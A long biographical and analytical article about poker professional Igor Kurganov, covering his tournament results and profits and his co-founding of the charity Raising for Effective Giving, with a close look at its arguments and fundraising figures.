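# Igor Kurganov: from high-stakes poker to effective giving

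## Upbringing, studies and tournament poker career

Igor Kurganov (born 5 May 1988) is a Russian-born professional poker player who grew up in Germany. Through most of the 2010s, he played in tournaments with some of the largest entry fees in poker. *Igor Kurganov*, a profile in Card Player magazine's results database, lists his prize money as $18,906,220. In 2014 he co-founded Raising for Effective Giving (REG), a charity that persuades poker players to donate part of their income, and he has argued for giving in the terms that players use about bets. In 2021 and 2022 he worked for a time on Elon Musk's charitable giving.

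REG is part of effective altruism, a philosophy and movement whose followers use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Effective giving, the part concerned with donations, means giving to the charities that achieve the most per dollar.

Every player in a poker tournament pays a fee, the buy-in, and gets a stack of chips with no cash value. A player who loses all their chips is out, though some events sell a second stack (a rebuy). The organiser keeps a small share of the buy-ins and pays the rest to the last players left, with prizes rising steeply towards first place. A finish high enough to win money is called a cash, and a tournament with a very large buy-in, $25,000 or more, is called a high roller. The usual game is no-limit hold'em, in which each player combines two private cards with five shared ones and may bet their whole stack at any moment.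 Before each hand, two players must bet fixed amounts, the small blind and the big blind. These rise as the tournament goes on, so players measure a stack by the number of big blinds in it.

Poker players judge a decision by its expected value (EV), the average of its possible results weighted by their probabilities. A bet that costs $100 and pays back $500 one time in four has an expected value of 0.25 × $500 − $100 = $25. Players call such a bet "+EV", even though it loses three times out of four. Professionals have to endure long losing runs and judge a decision separately from its result. GBS Schweiz, a Swiss organisation, published a post under Kurganov's name that uses the term "altruistic EV" for the same calculation with people's welfare in place of money.

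### Munich and the first Main Event

Kurganov's family moved from St Petersburg to Germany when he was young. He later studied mathematics in Munich, according to Chartable's *From Poker Star to Making Maximum Impact and Battling A.I*, a podcast listing that gives no dates and mentions no degree. At 29, he told Isle of Man Today that without poker he would probably have worked at a bank or a technology firm, and that his mathematical skill had helped him at the table. Neither source explains when or why he chose poker over a more conventional career.

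Kurganov first played poker as a pastime while he was a student. He played online as "lechuckpoker", usually for buy-ins of about $50, and then won a place in the Main Event of the World Series of Poker through a qualifier on PokerStars. The World Series is a summer festival of tournaments in Las Vegas, and its Main Event costs $10,000 to enter, about 200 times his usual buy-in. In a 2018 interview with PokerGO News, Kurganov recalled being impressed by every professional at the table, as he had seen such players only on television.

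Kurganov survived the first two days of play, went out gambling, got very drunk and woke at 1.30 in the afternoon, after Day 3 had started. His stack had held only 13 big blinds, and because blinds are still taken from an absent player's chips, he assumed he had none left. He was also losing money in casino games, where the house has the edge. "I didn't have the mindset of a professional at all," he said of that trip, adding that it was probably still the deepest Main Event run of his career.

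The date of this episode is uncertain. Kurganov said he was 21 and that the year "must have been 2010", but he had already turned 22 by that year's Main Event. Card Player's *$10,000 World Series of Poker Main Event* (2010) gives its start date as 5 July, two months after his birthday. If he was 21, the episode probably took place in the summer of 2009.

Tournament records do not settle the matter, because they list only players who won money and would not show a Day 3 exit in either 2009 or 2010. The Las Vegas Sun (2009) reported that 2,043 players returned for Day 3 on 10 July 2009, with 648 prizes available, and that about 810 remained that night. Everyone eliminated that day therefore won nothing. The 2010 field was larger and did not reach the prizes until the evening before Day 5, according to live updates from Card Player (2010).

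Some biographies say Kurganov first played a World Series event in 2013, winning about $70,000. That was presumably Kurganov's first paid finish there, and Kurganov's own account puts the first entry three or four years earlier, in 2009 or 2010. The earlier year seems somewhat more likely. Kurganov was 21 in January 2010, but the tournament on record for that month is the PokerStars Caribbean Adventure, where Kurganov finished 119th and won $20,000. Eight years later, Kurganov could easily have confused the two trips.

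### The main results

The step up to serious money came quickly. In 2011 Kurganov finished second to the French professional Bertrand "ElkY" Grospellier at a European Poker Tour event in Madrid, the first prize of more than $100,000. Card Player lists the following as the five largest prizes of the career, here in order of date:

| Date | Event | Buy-in | Place | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | European Poker Tour Grand Final, Monte Carlo | €25,000 | 1st | $1,428,300 |
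| June 2013 | GuangDong Ltd Asia Millions, Macau | HK$1,000,000 | 6th | $1,069,137 |
| April 2014 | European Poker Tour Grand Final, Monte Carlo | €100,000 | 3rd | $1,561,116 |
| August 2017 | PokerStars Championship, Barcelona | €50,000 | 1st | $1,275,071 |
| July 2019 | World Series of Poker, Las Vegas | $100,000 | 4th | $840,183 |

Kurganov won in Monte Carlo in 2012 by beating Daniel Negreanu, a Canadian and one of the world's best-known players. They played one-on-one for more than two and a half hours, and the lead changed several times, according to Card Player's *Igor Kurganov Beats Daniel Negreanu For European Poker Tour €25,000 High Roller* (2012). Philipp Gruissem, who later co-founded REG with Kurganov, came third.

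The final hand is a fair example of how expected value works. Negreanu bet his last six big blinds with ace-jack, and Kurganov called with king-three and won after a king fell among the shared cards. If Kurganov had already posted the big blind, as is usual in that position, calling cost five more big blinds to win seven, which is profitable if the call wins more than 5/12 of the time, or about 42 per cent. King-three wins only about one time in three against ace-jack, but slightly more than half the time against two random cards. Since Kurganov could not see Negreanu's cards, whether the call was good depends on how many weak hands Negreanu would have bet in the same spot, regardless of the king that fell.

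The following year, Kurganov reached three final tables at the Aussie Millions in Melbourne, then played the far bigger Macau event. Seventy-one players paid the HK$1 million buy-in (about US$130,000) and bought 54 more stacks between them, according to The Poker Practice's *Niklas Heinecker wins 2013 GDAM and $4.46m* (2013). Blinds rose so fast that the average stack at the final table was 15 big blinds. With stacks that short, players often have to go all in before the shared cards are dealt, so skill matters less. Kurganov finished sixth. Niklas Heinecker, a German who had previously played mainly online, won the event and HK$34.6 million.

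Kurganov won his largest prize for finishing third in the €100,000 event at Monte Carlo in 2014. Dan Colman won the event and received $2.1 million, according to Card Player. By February 2017, Kurganov had passed $12 million in recorded winnings and ranked first on Russia's all-time money list, and he would have ranked second on Germany's, according to PokerGO News. PokerGO News also reported that he joined Team PokerStars Pro, a group of professionals who represented the poker site, around the same time. He stayed on the team until November 2019.

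In June 2017 Kurganov won a World Series bracelet, the gold trophy given to the winner of each event, in the $10,000 Tag Team Championship. His partner was Liv Boeree, a British professional and fellow co-founder of REG. Each of the 102 teams had two to four players, who shared one stack of chips and could swap in and out freely, provided that each played at least one full round of the table. Card Player's *Liv Boeree and Igor Kurganov Win 2017 World Series of Poker $10,000* (2017) reports that Kurganov played most of the hands on the last day, including the one that eliminated Negreanu's team in third place.

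First prize was $273,964, or $136,982 each, and both winners pledged half of their share to REG, for a combined gift of $136,982. The Effective Altruism Foundation, which ran REG, confirmed the gift in its *Annual Review 2017* (2018). The pair calculated the gift before deducting the $10,000 buy-in, so it was slightly more than half of their net winnings. Kurganov said at the time that the money was nice but that winning the bracelets together mattered most.

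Kurganov then won in Barcelona in August, against a field of 86 entries, and later discussed the win with Craig Tapscott in *Final Table Takedown*, a feature in Card Player's magazine. Kurganov mentioned coming to expensive events better prepared in sleep, exercise, food and attention, and named two strengths, a feel for mathematical problems and "being better at putting myself in my opponents' shoes" than they were at putting themselves in Kurganov's.

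One hand from that final table shows the mathematical side. Negreanu was down to so few chips that posting the small blind put all of them in the pot. Kurganov held queen-jack, a hand that would ordinarily be worth a raise. Part of the profit in raising comes from the times when everybody folds and the raiser collects the blinds without a contest. A player who is already all-in cannot fold, so even if the others gave up, Kurganov would still have to beat Negreanu's cards, and put the average return at "something like 60 percent of the pot". Kurganov therefore just matched the big blind, made a pair of jacks and knocked Negreanu out in ninth place. Kurganov joked to Tapscott about having now eliminated Negreanu at three final tables and won all three events. (The streak ended in 2019, when Negreanu came second in the $100,000 event and Kurganov fourth.)

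When only Kurganov and Bartlomiej Machon were left, they made a deal over the prize money. Both were sure of at least second prize, so they were playing for the €325,000 difference between second and first. Kurganov valued each stack at that difference multiplied by the player's share of the chips, which gave €220,000 for himself and €105,000 for Machon. By the same measure, the blinds were worth €1,200 and €2,400 a hand. Machon wanted to settle, but Kurganov, who had about two-thirds of the chips and long experience of two-player games, wanted to play on. They compromised by dividing half of the €325,000 according to their chips, with a premium for Kurganov, and leaving the other half to the winner. This halved the stakes of the remaining hands, and the premium compensated Kurganov for the advantage he gave up by not playing for the full amount. Card Player's *€50,000 No-Limit Hold'em Eight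 Max* (2017) lists final payouts for first and second that are $252,402 apart, much less than the original difference.

Tapscott said Barcelona was Kurganov's twelfth tournament win. Card Player's own database still lists only 11, and the reason for the discrepancy is unclear.

### Winnings and profit

Kurganov had won $18.9 million in tournament prizes by August 2025, before subtracting the cost of entry, though results after 2019 add little to that total. It comes from 89 cashes, which average about $212,000 but vary greatly in size. The five prizes in the table add up to $6,173,807, about a third of the total.

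Kurganov's sixth-place finish in Macau paid HK$8.3 million, but his profit was smaller. Subtracting one HK$1 million buy-in leaves HK$7.3 million, about US$942,000. The published results do not show whether he bought a second stack. If he did, the profit falls to HK$6.3 million, about US$813,000.

The larger cost is the tournaments in which a player wins nothing, which do not appear in the database. For the $100,000 event of 2019, Card Player's *$100,000 No-Limit Hold'em* (2019) lists 99 entries and 15 prizes, so 84 entries lost the full $100,000. A player who won prizes in such events at the average rate would pay for 5.6 losing entries, or $560,000, for every prize, plus $100,000 for the winning entry. The average prize was about $640,000, so this player would slowly lose money while their recorded winnings grew to an impressive total.

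The loss comes from the organiser's cut. The 99 buy-ins made $9.9 million, of which $9,603,000 went into prizes, so the average entry returned $97,000, an expected loss of $3,000. To profit, a player has to outperform the rest of the field by more than that margin, and most players in high rollers are very good at poker. An interview with Steffen Sontheimer, another German high-roller player, on PokerGO's *Heads Up with Remko* includes the question of how many players in the world would be +EV at this level.

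A professional normally keeps only part of a prize. In a staking arrangement, backers pay part of the buy-in and receive the same share of any winnings. Strong players can charge a markup, selling a tenth of an entry for more than a tenth of its price, because on average they are expected to win more than the buy-in. Players also swap shares, each promising the other a few per cent of any prize. Both practices make a player's results steadier, which matters a great deal when a single entry costs $100,000 and usually loses.

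Backing, staking and swapping were common among the German players Kurganov came up alongside. He discussed all three, as well as "The Germans", in PokerGO's *Heads Up with Remko featuring Igor Kurganov* (2017). Sontheimer told Card Player about backers a player never meets and winners' photographs that show who owns a share of the result.

Kurganov's own percentages are private, so the ones used here are invented. If he had sold half of the Macau entry without markup and had not rebought, he would have paid HK$500,000, kept HK$4.15 million and made HK$3.65 million. That profit is about US$471,000, less than half of the prize on record. A swap could have raised or lowered the result. If Kurganov had exchanged 5 per cent with Heinecker, he would have owed HK$415,000 and received HK$1.73 million from the winner's prize. Over many tournaments, swaps between equally good players should roughly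 cancel out. Selling shares reduces a winning player's risk, but it also lowers their average profit unless the markup makes up for it.

Kurganov's net career profit is not public and cannot be worked out from his prizes alone, because it depends mostly on his return on buy-ins. For illustration, a 20 per cent return would mean that he spent about $15.8 million on entries and made about $3.2 million before backers took their share. A 5 per cent return would reduce that profit to $900,000.

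The total also leaves out some income. Card Player counts live tournaments, and online ones only where it has confirmed the players' real names. Kurganov told Tapscott he had played a few hundred small online tournaments against Machon alone, at $2,000 and $5,000 each, and games under a nickname would not normally count. The total also excludes what PokerStars paid him for representing the site, since that is not prize money.

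## How Kurganov came to effective altruism and co-founded REG

Kurganov helped found REG in July 2014, within three months of winning his largest prize. The charity grew out of conversations between professional poker players with money to give and a group of Swiss effective altruists who had firm views on where it should go.

### The players and the philosopher

*Poker Players Use Science To Effectively Give To Charities* (Goldstein, 2014), a radio report for the American network NPR, told the story through Liv Boeree. Some time after winning a $1.6 million prize, Boeree and other professionals at tournaments began asking one another, "What are we really contributing to the world?" Boeree did not want people to remember her only for being good at a game and making money from it.

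Meanwhile, Adriano Mannino, a Swiss philosopher who studies ethics, was struggling to persuade people in rich countries to take up effective giving. Calling some charities especially effective means calling others less effective, and many people found that cold. Some newspaper articles said he should praise all altruistic efforts equally. Mannino wanted donors who had money and were comfortable with rankings. According to Goldstein, poker players suited him because they already accept that some hands always beat others, as three of a kind beats two pair.

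Mannino has continued to work on how to choose whom to help. The Parmenides Foundation's profile *Adriano Mannino* lists a 2021 book on triage, the problem of whom to treat first when there is not enough care for everyone.

Mutual friends put Boeree in touch with Mannino, and she went to Switzerland and had dinner with him. "They completely sold me," she told Goldstein. In her video talk *To be a better philanthropist, think like a poker player*, Boeree adds that the effective altruists wanted to ask her and some friends about raising funds through the poker industry. The two accounts are consistent if Mannino's circle had already thought of poker players before the dinner. The claim that some charities are hundreds of times more effective than others convinced Boeree. If that is right, the choice of charity can matter far more than the size of the gift, because $1,000 given to one charity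 does as much good as $100,000 given to a charity one-hundredth as effective.

Philipp Gruissem, a German poker professional, went to Uganda to see aid projects for himself. GBS Schweiz's *Helping people through poker* (2014) quotes his conclusion that $500 could help 1,000 people there but would hardly be enough to help one in a rich country. "To me, all humans are equal," Gruissem said, and he therefore supported the most cost-effective projects. The post gives no date for the trip, so it is unclear whether the visit changed his mind or confirmed what he already believed.

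How Kurganov himself came to effective altruism is harder to trace. Goldstein does not mention him, and Boeree does not name the friends who met the effective altruists with her. He may have been at the dinner, or he may have heard the arguments from Gruissem or someone else. The written accounts of the founding do not cover when he first came across the movement or what persuaded him. He has talked about REG mostly in interviews, including a PokerNews podcast with Gruissem in 2014. Another podcast, Upstream's *The Legacy of Effective Altruism with Igor Kurganov* (2024), spends less than three of its roughly 47 minutes on his "Journey into Effective Altruism". According to Tapscott, Kurganov was prouder of founding REG than of anything else, although poker was a huge passion.

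### The launch and the list of founders

REG launched on 3 July 2014 in Las Vegas, during the World Series of Poker. Members promised to donate at least 2 per cent of their winnings and wore a patch with the charity's initials when they played. Later that year REG had about 50 professional players as members, according to *Effective Altruism*, a page by the Giordano Bruno Stiftung, a German foundation that supported the project. Many of them were German, and Daniel Negreanu wrote on Twitter that he "couldn't be more impressed with the consciousness of 'The Germans'".

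REG recommended a few charities, including some that hand out deworming medicine or bed nets against malaria, and left out the biggest and best-known ones. Goldstein reports that one key criterion was how much money a charity needs to save one life. That measure suits bed nets better than deworming, whose supporters mostly claimed gains in schooling and later income. To rank both on one list, someone has to decide how much extra income is worth as much as a life, and people who agree on the evidence can still disagree about that.

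Accounts of who founded REG differ. *Raising for Effective Giving*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, names four professional players: Boeree, Kurganov, Gruissem and Stefan Huber. Tapscott named the same four in 2017. Chartable credits only Kurganov and Boeree, while Goldstein credits Boeree and Mannino "along with a few other people". The Giordano Bruno Stiftung says that its Swiss sister organisation, GBS Schweiz, founded REG together with the players, but names no individuals.

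Some lists of REG's founders leave out Huber and add the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF). The lists differ partly because EAF grew out of GBS Schweiz and had become a separate body by December 2015. To list EAF as a founder of REG in July 2014 is to use a later name for the Swiss group. Caviola, who co-founded EAF and used to direct it, describes it in *effective altruism* as an incubator with REG as one of its projects.

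Most likely, Mannino's group provided the idea and an organisation to run it, while the players contributed their names and their access to other players. In that case, Mannino counts as a founder only if the word includes the people behind the parent organisation. Kurganov's status as a founder is not in dispute, since he appears on every list that names more than one player.

### The reply to Dan Colman

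Three weeks after the launch, Kurganov set out his reasons in a written answer to another player, Dan Colman. Colman, a 23-year-old American, had won the Monte Carlo event in which Kurganov came third, and then won the Big One for One Drop, a World Series tournament with a $1 million buy-in. Card Player's *Daniel Colman Wins $15.3 Million In 2014 Big One For One Drop* (2014) reports that he declined to speak to the general press and gave the broadcaster ESPN only a short interview about the charity linked to the event. Las Vegas Sun's *Big One For One Drop Results* (2014) compared his exit to a bank robber's. The professional Gavin Griffin took his side in *Poker Questions Asked And Answered*, telling a reader that Colman "doesn't owe anybody an interview".

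Colman explained himself in a forum post. He wrote that living at the mercy of luck is stressful and that he would never recommend that anyone try to become a professional. He said the losers lose far more than the winners win, and much of it is money they cannot afford to lose. He objected to advertising for gambling, as he did for cigarettes and alcohol. He admitted he was conflicted because he profited from a game that "targets peoples weaknesses".

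The result of the tournament Colman won is consistent with the arithmetic, at least in direction. Thirty-four of the 42 players lost $1 million each, $34 million in total, while the eight who won prizes made a combined profit of about $29.3 million. The other $4.7 million went to the One Drop Foundation, which works on clean water, in place of the organiser's usual cut. However, these losers were professionals and wealthy businesspeople, and Colman was worried about people with much less money.

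Kurganov and a co-author published their reply on 25 July 2014. They "completely agree" with Colman about the losers. Their test is whether a player's actions help more people than they harm. If so, the actions are +EV for the world, and the player should go ahead unless another option would do even more good.

#### Stress and other careers

The reply first addresses the stress of professional poker. Kurganov and his co-author ask what other job would give players as much power to do good, equivalent to millions of dollars, and suppose that it would be about as stressful. They add that many professionals would find it harder to succeed in such a job, so poker is probably their best career for helping others.

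They give no evidence about stress in other jobs. Kurganov thought he might otherwise have worked at a bank or technology firm, which would have paid him a monthly salary. Boeree, by contrast, told Goldstein in December 2014 that she had not had any poker winnings to donate since REG started.

The two sides are also talking about different people. Colman was warning those who might try to turn professional, while the reply is about "us", players who had already succeeded. Both could be right, because poker may be a bad gamble for most newcomers and still be the best job available to the few who have succeeded at it.

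#### Would someone else have won the money?

The next argument is about replaceability. If a given professional did not play, somebody else would win the money, so much of the harm to losing players would happen anyway. That other winner would also be less likely to give to a cost-effective charity than someone with Colman's concern for others. Kurganov and the co-author concede that each additional professional makes playing for a living a little more attractive to newcomers, which adds to the expected harm. They weigh this against the chance successful players have to speak about poker's dark sides and steer the game in a better direction.

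How much this reduces the harm depends on who takes the empty seat. Suppose a professional wins $100,000 a year from amateurs and then retires. If an equally good professional takes their place, the amateurs still lose $100,000. If nobody that good is available, they keep much of it. The argument also works better for one player than for professionals as a group, which is whom REG was addressing. Any single professional may be replaceable, but if all of them stopped, none would be left to win the amateurs' money.

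Even if replacement were certain, taking part could still be wrong. A moneylender who preys on gamblers might truthfully say that a rival would lend to the same people on the same terms. That is a serious defence for someone who judges actions only by their consequences, but most people would still think the moneylender was doing something wrong, because they believe one should not profit from other people's weaknesses, whoever else might do so. Colman seems to have had something like this in mind when he called himself conflicted, and replaceability does not answer it. In fairness to Kurganov, the reply is only that a professional causes "considerably less counterfactual harm than you might think".

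The reply also compares poker players with charities. A charity that buys computers helps support working conditions that amount to slavery, and its greenhouse gas emissions can be expected to harm some people. But charities do more good than harm, so almost nobody concludes that they should close. Kurganov and his co-author think the same reasoning applies to a professional poker player who gives winnings away effectively.

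The comparison shows that causing some harm is not enough to condemn a career, but it is weaker as a defence of poker in particular. A charity could buy computers from a better supplier and carry on as before. A professional player's profit consists of other players' losses, so the harm is the source of the donation. A charity also exists to do charitable work, while a poker player may keep nearly all the money.

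#### What the winnings can do

The argument depends mostly on how much good a donation can do. Citing the charity evaluator GiveWell, Kurganov and his co-author write that $500 a year given to a group such as Deworm the World protects 1,000 children from parasitic worms, at 50 cents per child. They say treatment improves the children's health, prevents some deaths, and raises school attendance and later earnings. They add that a few dollars pay for an extra year of school in the poorest countries, compared with hundreds or thousands in rich ones, and that basic health programmes raise attendance more than other educational projects do. They conclude that the number of people players can help "far outweighs" the number they harm, and that the harm is less severe.

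The $500 figure dates from 2014 and should not be taken as GiveWell's current estimate. Similar claims were common among effective altruists then: the Giordano Bruno Stiftung wrote that €200 could protect several hundred children and that treated children went on to earn 23 per cent more. "Protect" here means "treat", and a child who would never have had worms gains little from treatment. Comparing a thousand treated children with the number of losing poker players therefore also requires an estimate of the average benefit per child.

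REG asked for at least 2 per cent. Suppose a professional wins $100,000 a year from amateurs, and other professionals would otherwise have won $80,000 of it. The amateurs then lose $20,000 more because this player is there. A 2 per cent donation is $2,000, so for the argument to hold, each dollar given has to do at least ten times as much good as a dollar lost does harm. If the player gives half, each dollar given needs to do only 0.4 times as much.

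Ten to one is not an absurd requirement. By the reply's own figures, $2,000 would protect 4,000 children for a year, and many people would think that worth $20,000 in gambling losses. If the charities are anywhere near as good as Kurganov believed, then, even a 2 per cent donor could help more than harm. But the reply also says that a player should look for the course of action with the highest expected value, and someone who keeps $98,000 could obviously do more good by giving more of it away. Kurganov and the co-author end with the motto "Forget self, gain wealth!", which turns round a phrase in Colman's post about gaining wealth and forgetting everyone else. It describes a player who gives most of the winnings far better than one who gives 2 per cent. (Kurganov's own pledge after the 2017 team event was far above the minimum.)

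The reply also says that players should feel more conflicted about "not playing, not donating" than about doing both, but this leaves out the option of quitting poker and donating from another income. Only the opening argument about careers counts against that option, and it rests on guesses about how much players would earn in other careers and how stressful they would find them.

#### Publicity

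The last part of the reply addresses Colman's refusal to give interviews, which Negreanu had reported was because he did not want to promote poker. Kurganov and the co-author answer that someone who thinks poker does harm should accept every interview, use it to make a difference, give money and urge others to give. They quote Negreanu's suggestion that Colman could "educate others about the dangers of this lifestyle". They add that if poker were the world's most urgent problem, most of the money should go towards reducing the harm it causes. They consider that hard to defend when, by their figures, about a billion people live on less than a dollar a day and about ten million children die every year as a result.

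Colman had done a little of this by talking to ESPN about the charity. His objection to advertising also deserves a fuller answer. A 23-year-old who has just won $15.3 million advertises poker whatever he says, and viewers may remember the money better than the warning. REG faced the same difficulty, since its appeal relied on well-known players winning in public. The difficulty became greater for Kurganov once he represented PokerStars, which makes its money from people playing poker. The reply is still right that a famous winner can raise money that an unknown donor cannot. Whether that outweighs the effect of attracting more players is an empirical question, and Kurganov and the co-author don't estimate either effect.

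In an interview carried by Giving Compass, Boeree recalled an effective altruist taking her aside to talk about her poker playing and saying, "you need to stop." He thought she should instead travel the world persuading rich people to give more effectively. Boeree immediately felt guilty, and said she probably did have talents that would be better used on something other than playing poker or raising money through it.

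## How REG raised money and what it achieved

REG's members could try to persuade rich people to give effectively without leaving poker, because some of their opponents were rich.

### Pledge, patch and charities

Accounts differ on whether REG's minimum pledge is 2 per cent of winnings or of profit. At the launch it was winnings, but PokerGO News later described it as yearly profit. A tournament player who wins $1 million in prizes after paying $900,000 in buy-ins would owe $20,000 on winnings but only $2,000 on profit.

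Pledges from ordinary members probably made up only a small part of what REG raised. PokerGO News counts over 300 members, up from about 50 in 2014. If 300 members each made $100,000 a year in profit and gave 2 per cent, REG would raise $600,000 a year. In 2018 it raised more than eight times that. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) wrote in its plans for 2018 that most of the money came from a few large gifts by high-stakes players.

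REG advertised through a sleeve patch. The most visible place to wear it is the final table of the World Series Main Event, which at least one REG player reached every year from 2014 to 2017, according to the Effective Altruism Foundation's review of 2017. The two who reached it in 2017 were Jack Sinclair, who finished eighth, and Ben Pollak, who finished third and gave $105,000.

REG sent the money to a short list of charities, about eight by early 2017. Boeree divides them into three areas: poverty, animal welfare, and research on existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. She advises donors to look for neglected problems and for charities that provide the most help per dollar, have measurable results and are open about what they do. The results of giving out bed nets are easy to measure, but those of existential risk research are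 hard to measure because nobody can count the catastrophes it prevented. Boeree allows for this by calling the charities either highly effective or "projected to be very effective". Poker players are used to betting on estimates, but unlike donors to this kind of research, they play enough hands to find out whether their estimates are any good.

Poker players were comfortable with rankings, and they also had practical advantages as donors. One tournament can pay a young player millions of dollars, and high-stakes players keep meeting at the same events, so a fundraiser can get to know them. Michael Dickens, an effective altruism donor who assessed REG, reports in *More on REG's Room for More Funding* (2015) that personal contact had worked best. A reader commenting on the article added that leading players are minor celebrities who care about their image, unlike professionals in some other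 games.

Kurganov's role is clearest in public, as a co-founder and a well-known supporter and donor, most visibly after the 2017 team event. Paid staff did the daily work under an executive director, Ruairi Donnelly. The most valuable thing Kurganov could offer was probably access to donors, because he had spent years playing poker with people who could give six-figure sums. But EAF's accounts do not show which founder brought in which donor, so it is impossible to tell how much of the total is due to him.

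### The money year by year

The first large gift came from Martin Jacobson, a Swedish professional and REG member who won the Main Event in November 2014. Jacobson gave $250,000 of the $10 million prize, or 2.5 per cent, slightly more than the minimum pledge.

*My Cause Selection* (Dickens, 2015) adds up REG's quarterly reports: $38,000 in the third quarter of 2014, $369,000 in the fourth, and $57,000 and $153,000 in the first two quarters of 2015, for a total of $617,000. If Jacobson's gift fell in the fourth quarter of 2014, as the timing suggests, one player's winnings supplied two-fifths of the money REG raised in its first year.

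REG's parent organisation, GBS Schweiz, received $178,000 of the $617,000. Animal charities and their evaluator received $125,000, and $53,000 went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on making advanced AI safe. Less conventional groups concerned with animals received $45,000. Most of the remaining $216,000 went to charities that GiveWell recommends. EAF later removed gifts to itself and to REG from the totals for 2014 and 2015, which seems right, since money that a fundraiser gives to its parent organisation has not yet helped anyone else. Without the GBS Schweiz money, the first year's total is $439,000.

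The next big source was matching drives. The Life You Can Save's *You Donate. They Match. Announcing our new partnership with Double Up Drive!* (2021) explains that the organisers choose a list of charities and major donors pledge to match other people's gifts to them, up to a limit. A $100 gift then brings the charity $200. In 2016 the players Dan Smith and Martin Crowley ran a drive that raised $1.7 million, mostly for GiveWell's recommended charities, according to the *EA Newsletter* (2017). At about that time, Boeree said REG had raised just over $2 million since its launch. If that total includes the whole drive, REG raised almost nothing else after its first year.

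Poker sites also contributed. In 2017 PokerStars gave about $230,000 to MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that studied existential risk, through a partnership with REG at PokerStars' two largest online tournament series. Its rival 888poker gave $90,000 to charities on GiveWell's list. Kurganov represented PokerStars that year, but EAF does not say who arranged the partnership. When EAF wrote its annual review, REG had raised just over $1 million in 2017, and EAF hoped that a matching drive then under way would increase that total up to threefold.

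In December 2018 the matching drive, now called the Double Up Drive, raised $5,437,174. *EA Organization Updates* (Gertler, 2020) reports that the 2019 drive raised $3,421,524, including $640,000 for four organisations close to the movement, such as the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. REG promised to publish, later in 2020, an analysis of how much of this money donors would have given anyway.

Caviola says REG raised over $14 million from poker players. The figure is undated but fits mid-2020. REG had raised about $2 million by early 2017 and somewhat over $4 million more by the end of that year. It then raised about $5 million in 2018 and perhaps $3 million in 2019.

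### EAF's accounts for 2018

EAF judged REG by its counterfactual donations, which exclude money that donors would have given without encouragement. EAF's definition was slightly generous, because it also counted money that would otherwise have gone to far less effective charities. If a player who was going to give $100,000 to a local hospital gave it to a bed-net charity instead, REG could count the full $100,000, although the hospital lost the same amount.

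In its report on its 2018 fundraising, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) counted all of the Double Up Drive's matching funds as counterfactual because the matchers had learned about effective altruism through REG. These funds came to $2,718,587, half of the drive's $5,437,174 total.

EAF was much more cautious about the other half. The charities had advertised the drive themselves, so many donors would probably have given anyway. For each donor of $10,000 or more, EAF looked at past giving and asked the donor and the charity about it. Where it had no information, it assumed only 10 per cent of the gift was due to the match. The average for these donors was 15 per cent, and EAF applied that figure to the smaller donors.

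The published total does not quite follow from this method. EAF counted $3,251,377 from the drive. Subtracting the matching funds leaves $532,790, which is 19.6 per cent of the other half, whereas 15 per cent would have been $407,788. Perhaps 15 per cent was a simple average over donors, and the largest gifts depended more on the match than the others did. Or EAF may have added a separate amount, since the gap is within two dollars of $125,000, though that could be a coincidence. The discrepancy changes REG's counterfactual total by about 2 per cent.

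Either percentage is plausible. The Life You Can Save cites a 2006 study from the National Bureau of Economic Research in which announcing a match increased the size of donations by 20 per cent. At that rate, a $100 gift becomes $120, so about 17 per cent of the larger gift is due to the match. People who give only because of the match would push the share higher.

REG's other donations brought its counterfactual total for 2018 to $5,160,173. EAF estimated REG's cost at $68,505, or about $75 raised for every dollar spent.

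The cost figure is rough because EAF had stopped keeping separate accounts for each project. It estimated that REG and a second service, which helped European donors give tax-deductibly to foreign charities, together cost $171,263, and it assigned 40 per cent of this to REG based on the number and size of the donations. That is a reasonable way to divide the cost of processing payments, but it is less convincing for the time spent getting to know rich poker players, which need not depend on how many gifts they make.

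EAF also estimated what its staff could have donated if they had taken very well-paid jobs instead, using a "crude" figure of $250,000 a year for each full-time post. The two projects used 1.5 posts, for a total of $375,000. Adding 40 per cent of that, or $150,000, to REG's cost raises it to $218,505 and lowers the return to about $24 per dollar.

The table recalculates the return with other assumptions. "Staff time" means the donations that staff gave up by not taking better-paid jobs.

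| Assumption | Donations counted | Cost | Raised per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAF's estimate, expenses only | $5,160,173 | $68,505 | $75 |
| Expenses and staff time | $5,160,173 | $218,505 | $24 |
| The same, with half of the matching funds | $3,800,880 | $218,505 | $17 |
| The same, with none of the matching funds | $2,441,586 | $218,505 | $11 |
| All matching funds, but REG bears the full cost of both projects | $5,160,173 | $546,263 | $9 |
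| No matching funds, and REG bears the full cost of both projects | $2,441,586 | $546,263 | $4 |

REG shows a net gain in every row, but the return depends heavily on judgements about how much staff time to charge to REG and how much credit it deserves for the matchers. Full credit for the matchers seems too high. Smith founded the Double Up Drive in 2014, the year REG launched, so he was already raising money for charity and might have come across effective giving some other way. EAF accepted that some donors would have found effective giving without REG, but it thought the effect fairly minor and pointed out that it had also not counted people who gave to the recommended charities without ever contacting REG.

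EAF expected its advice to major donors to result in $10–20 million of gifts in 2018. It left these gifts out of its fundraising figures because it thought there was a more than 75 per cent chance that most of the money would have gone to the same causes anyway.

The year 2018 was also a flattering one to measure. EAF did little to find new donors and concentrated on keeping the most important ones, so the 2018 costs leave out most of the work of winning them over. In 2017 the same two projects cost $289,618 and produced about $4.6 million in counterfactual donations, or $16 per dollar before staff time. The equivalent figure for 2018 is $32. (EAF gives $34 at one point, but its own numbers divide to 32.)

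### Why REG stopped growing

A return of $75 is an average over everything REG did. Someone thinking of donating needs to know how much the next dollar would raise, which can be far less.

In 2015, when deciding where to donate, Dickens estimated how much good a dollar to REG did. REG reported raising $10 for every dollar spent in 2014, but Dickens did not value all the charities equally. Under one set of weights, a dollar to MIRI counted as 1, a dollar to GBS Schweiz as 0.2 and a dollar to GiveWell's charities as 0.1. The $617,000 was then worth about as much as $156,000 given to MIRI, against estimated costs of $100,000. A second set of weights, which favoured animal charities, gave nearly the same result. Dickens concluded that a dollar to REG did about as much good as $1.50 given directly to the best charity, and decided to give REG all of that year's donation budget.

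The result depends on the weights, which Dickens acknowledged were guesses. Someone who thought GiveWell's charities were as good as MIRI would have found REG much more attractive. Dickens also wrote that a fall in REG's return to 5:1 would probably rule out a donation unless charities concerned with the far future received more money. The return was already down to about 6:1, based on the essay's figures of $617,000 raised for $100,000.

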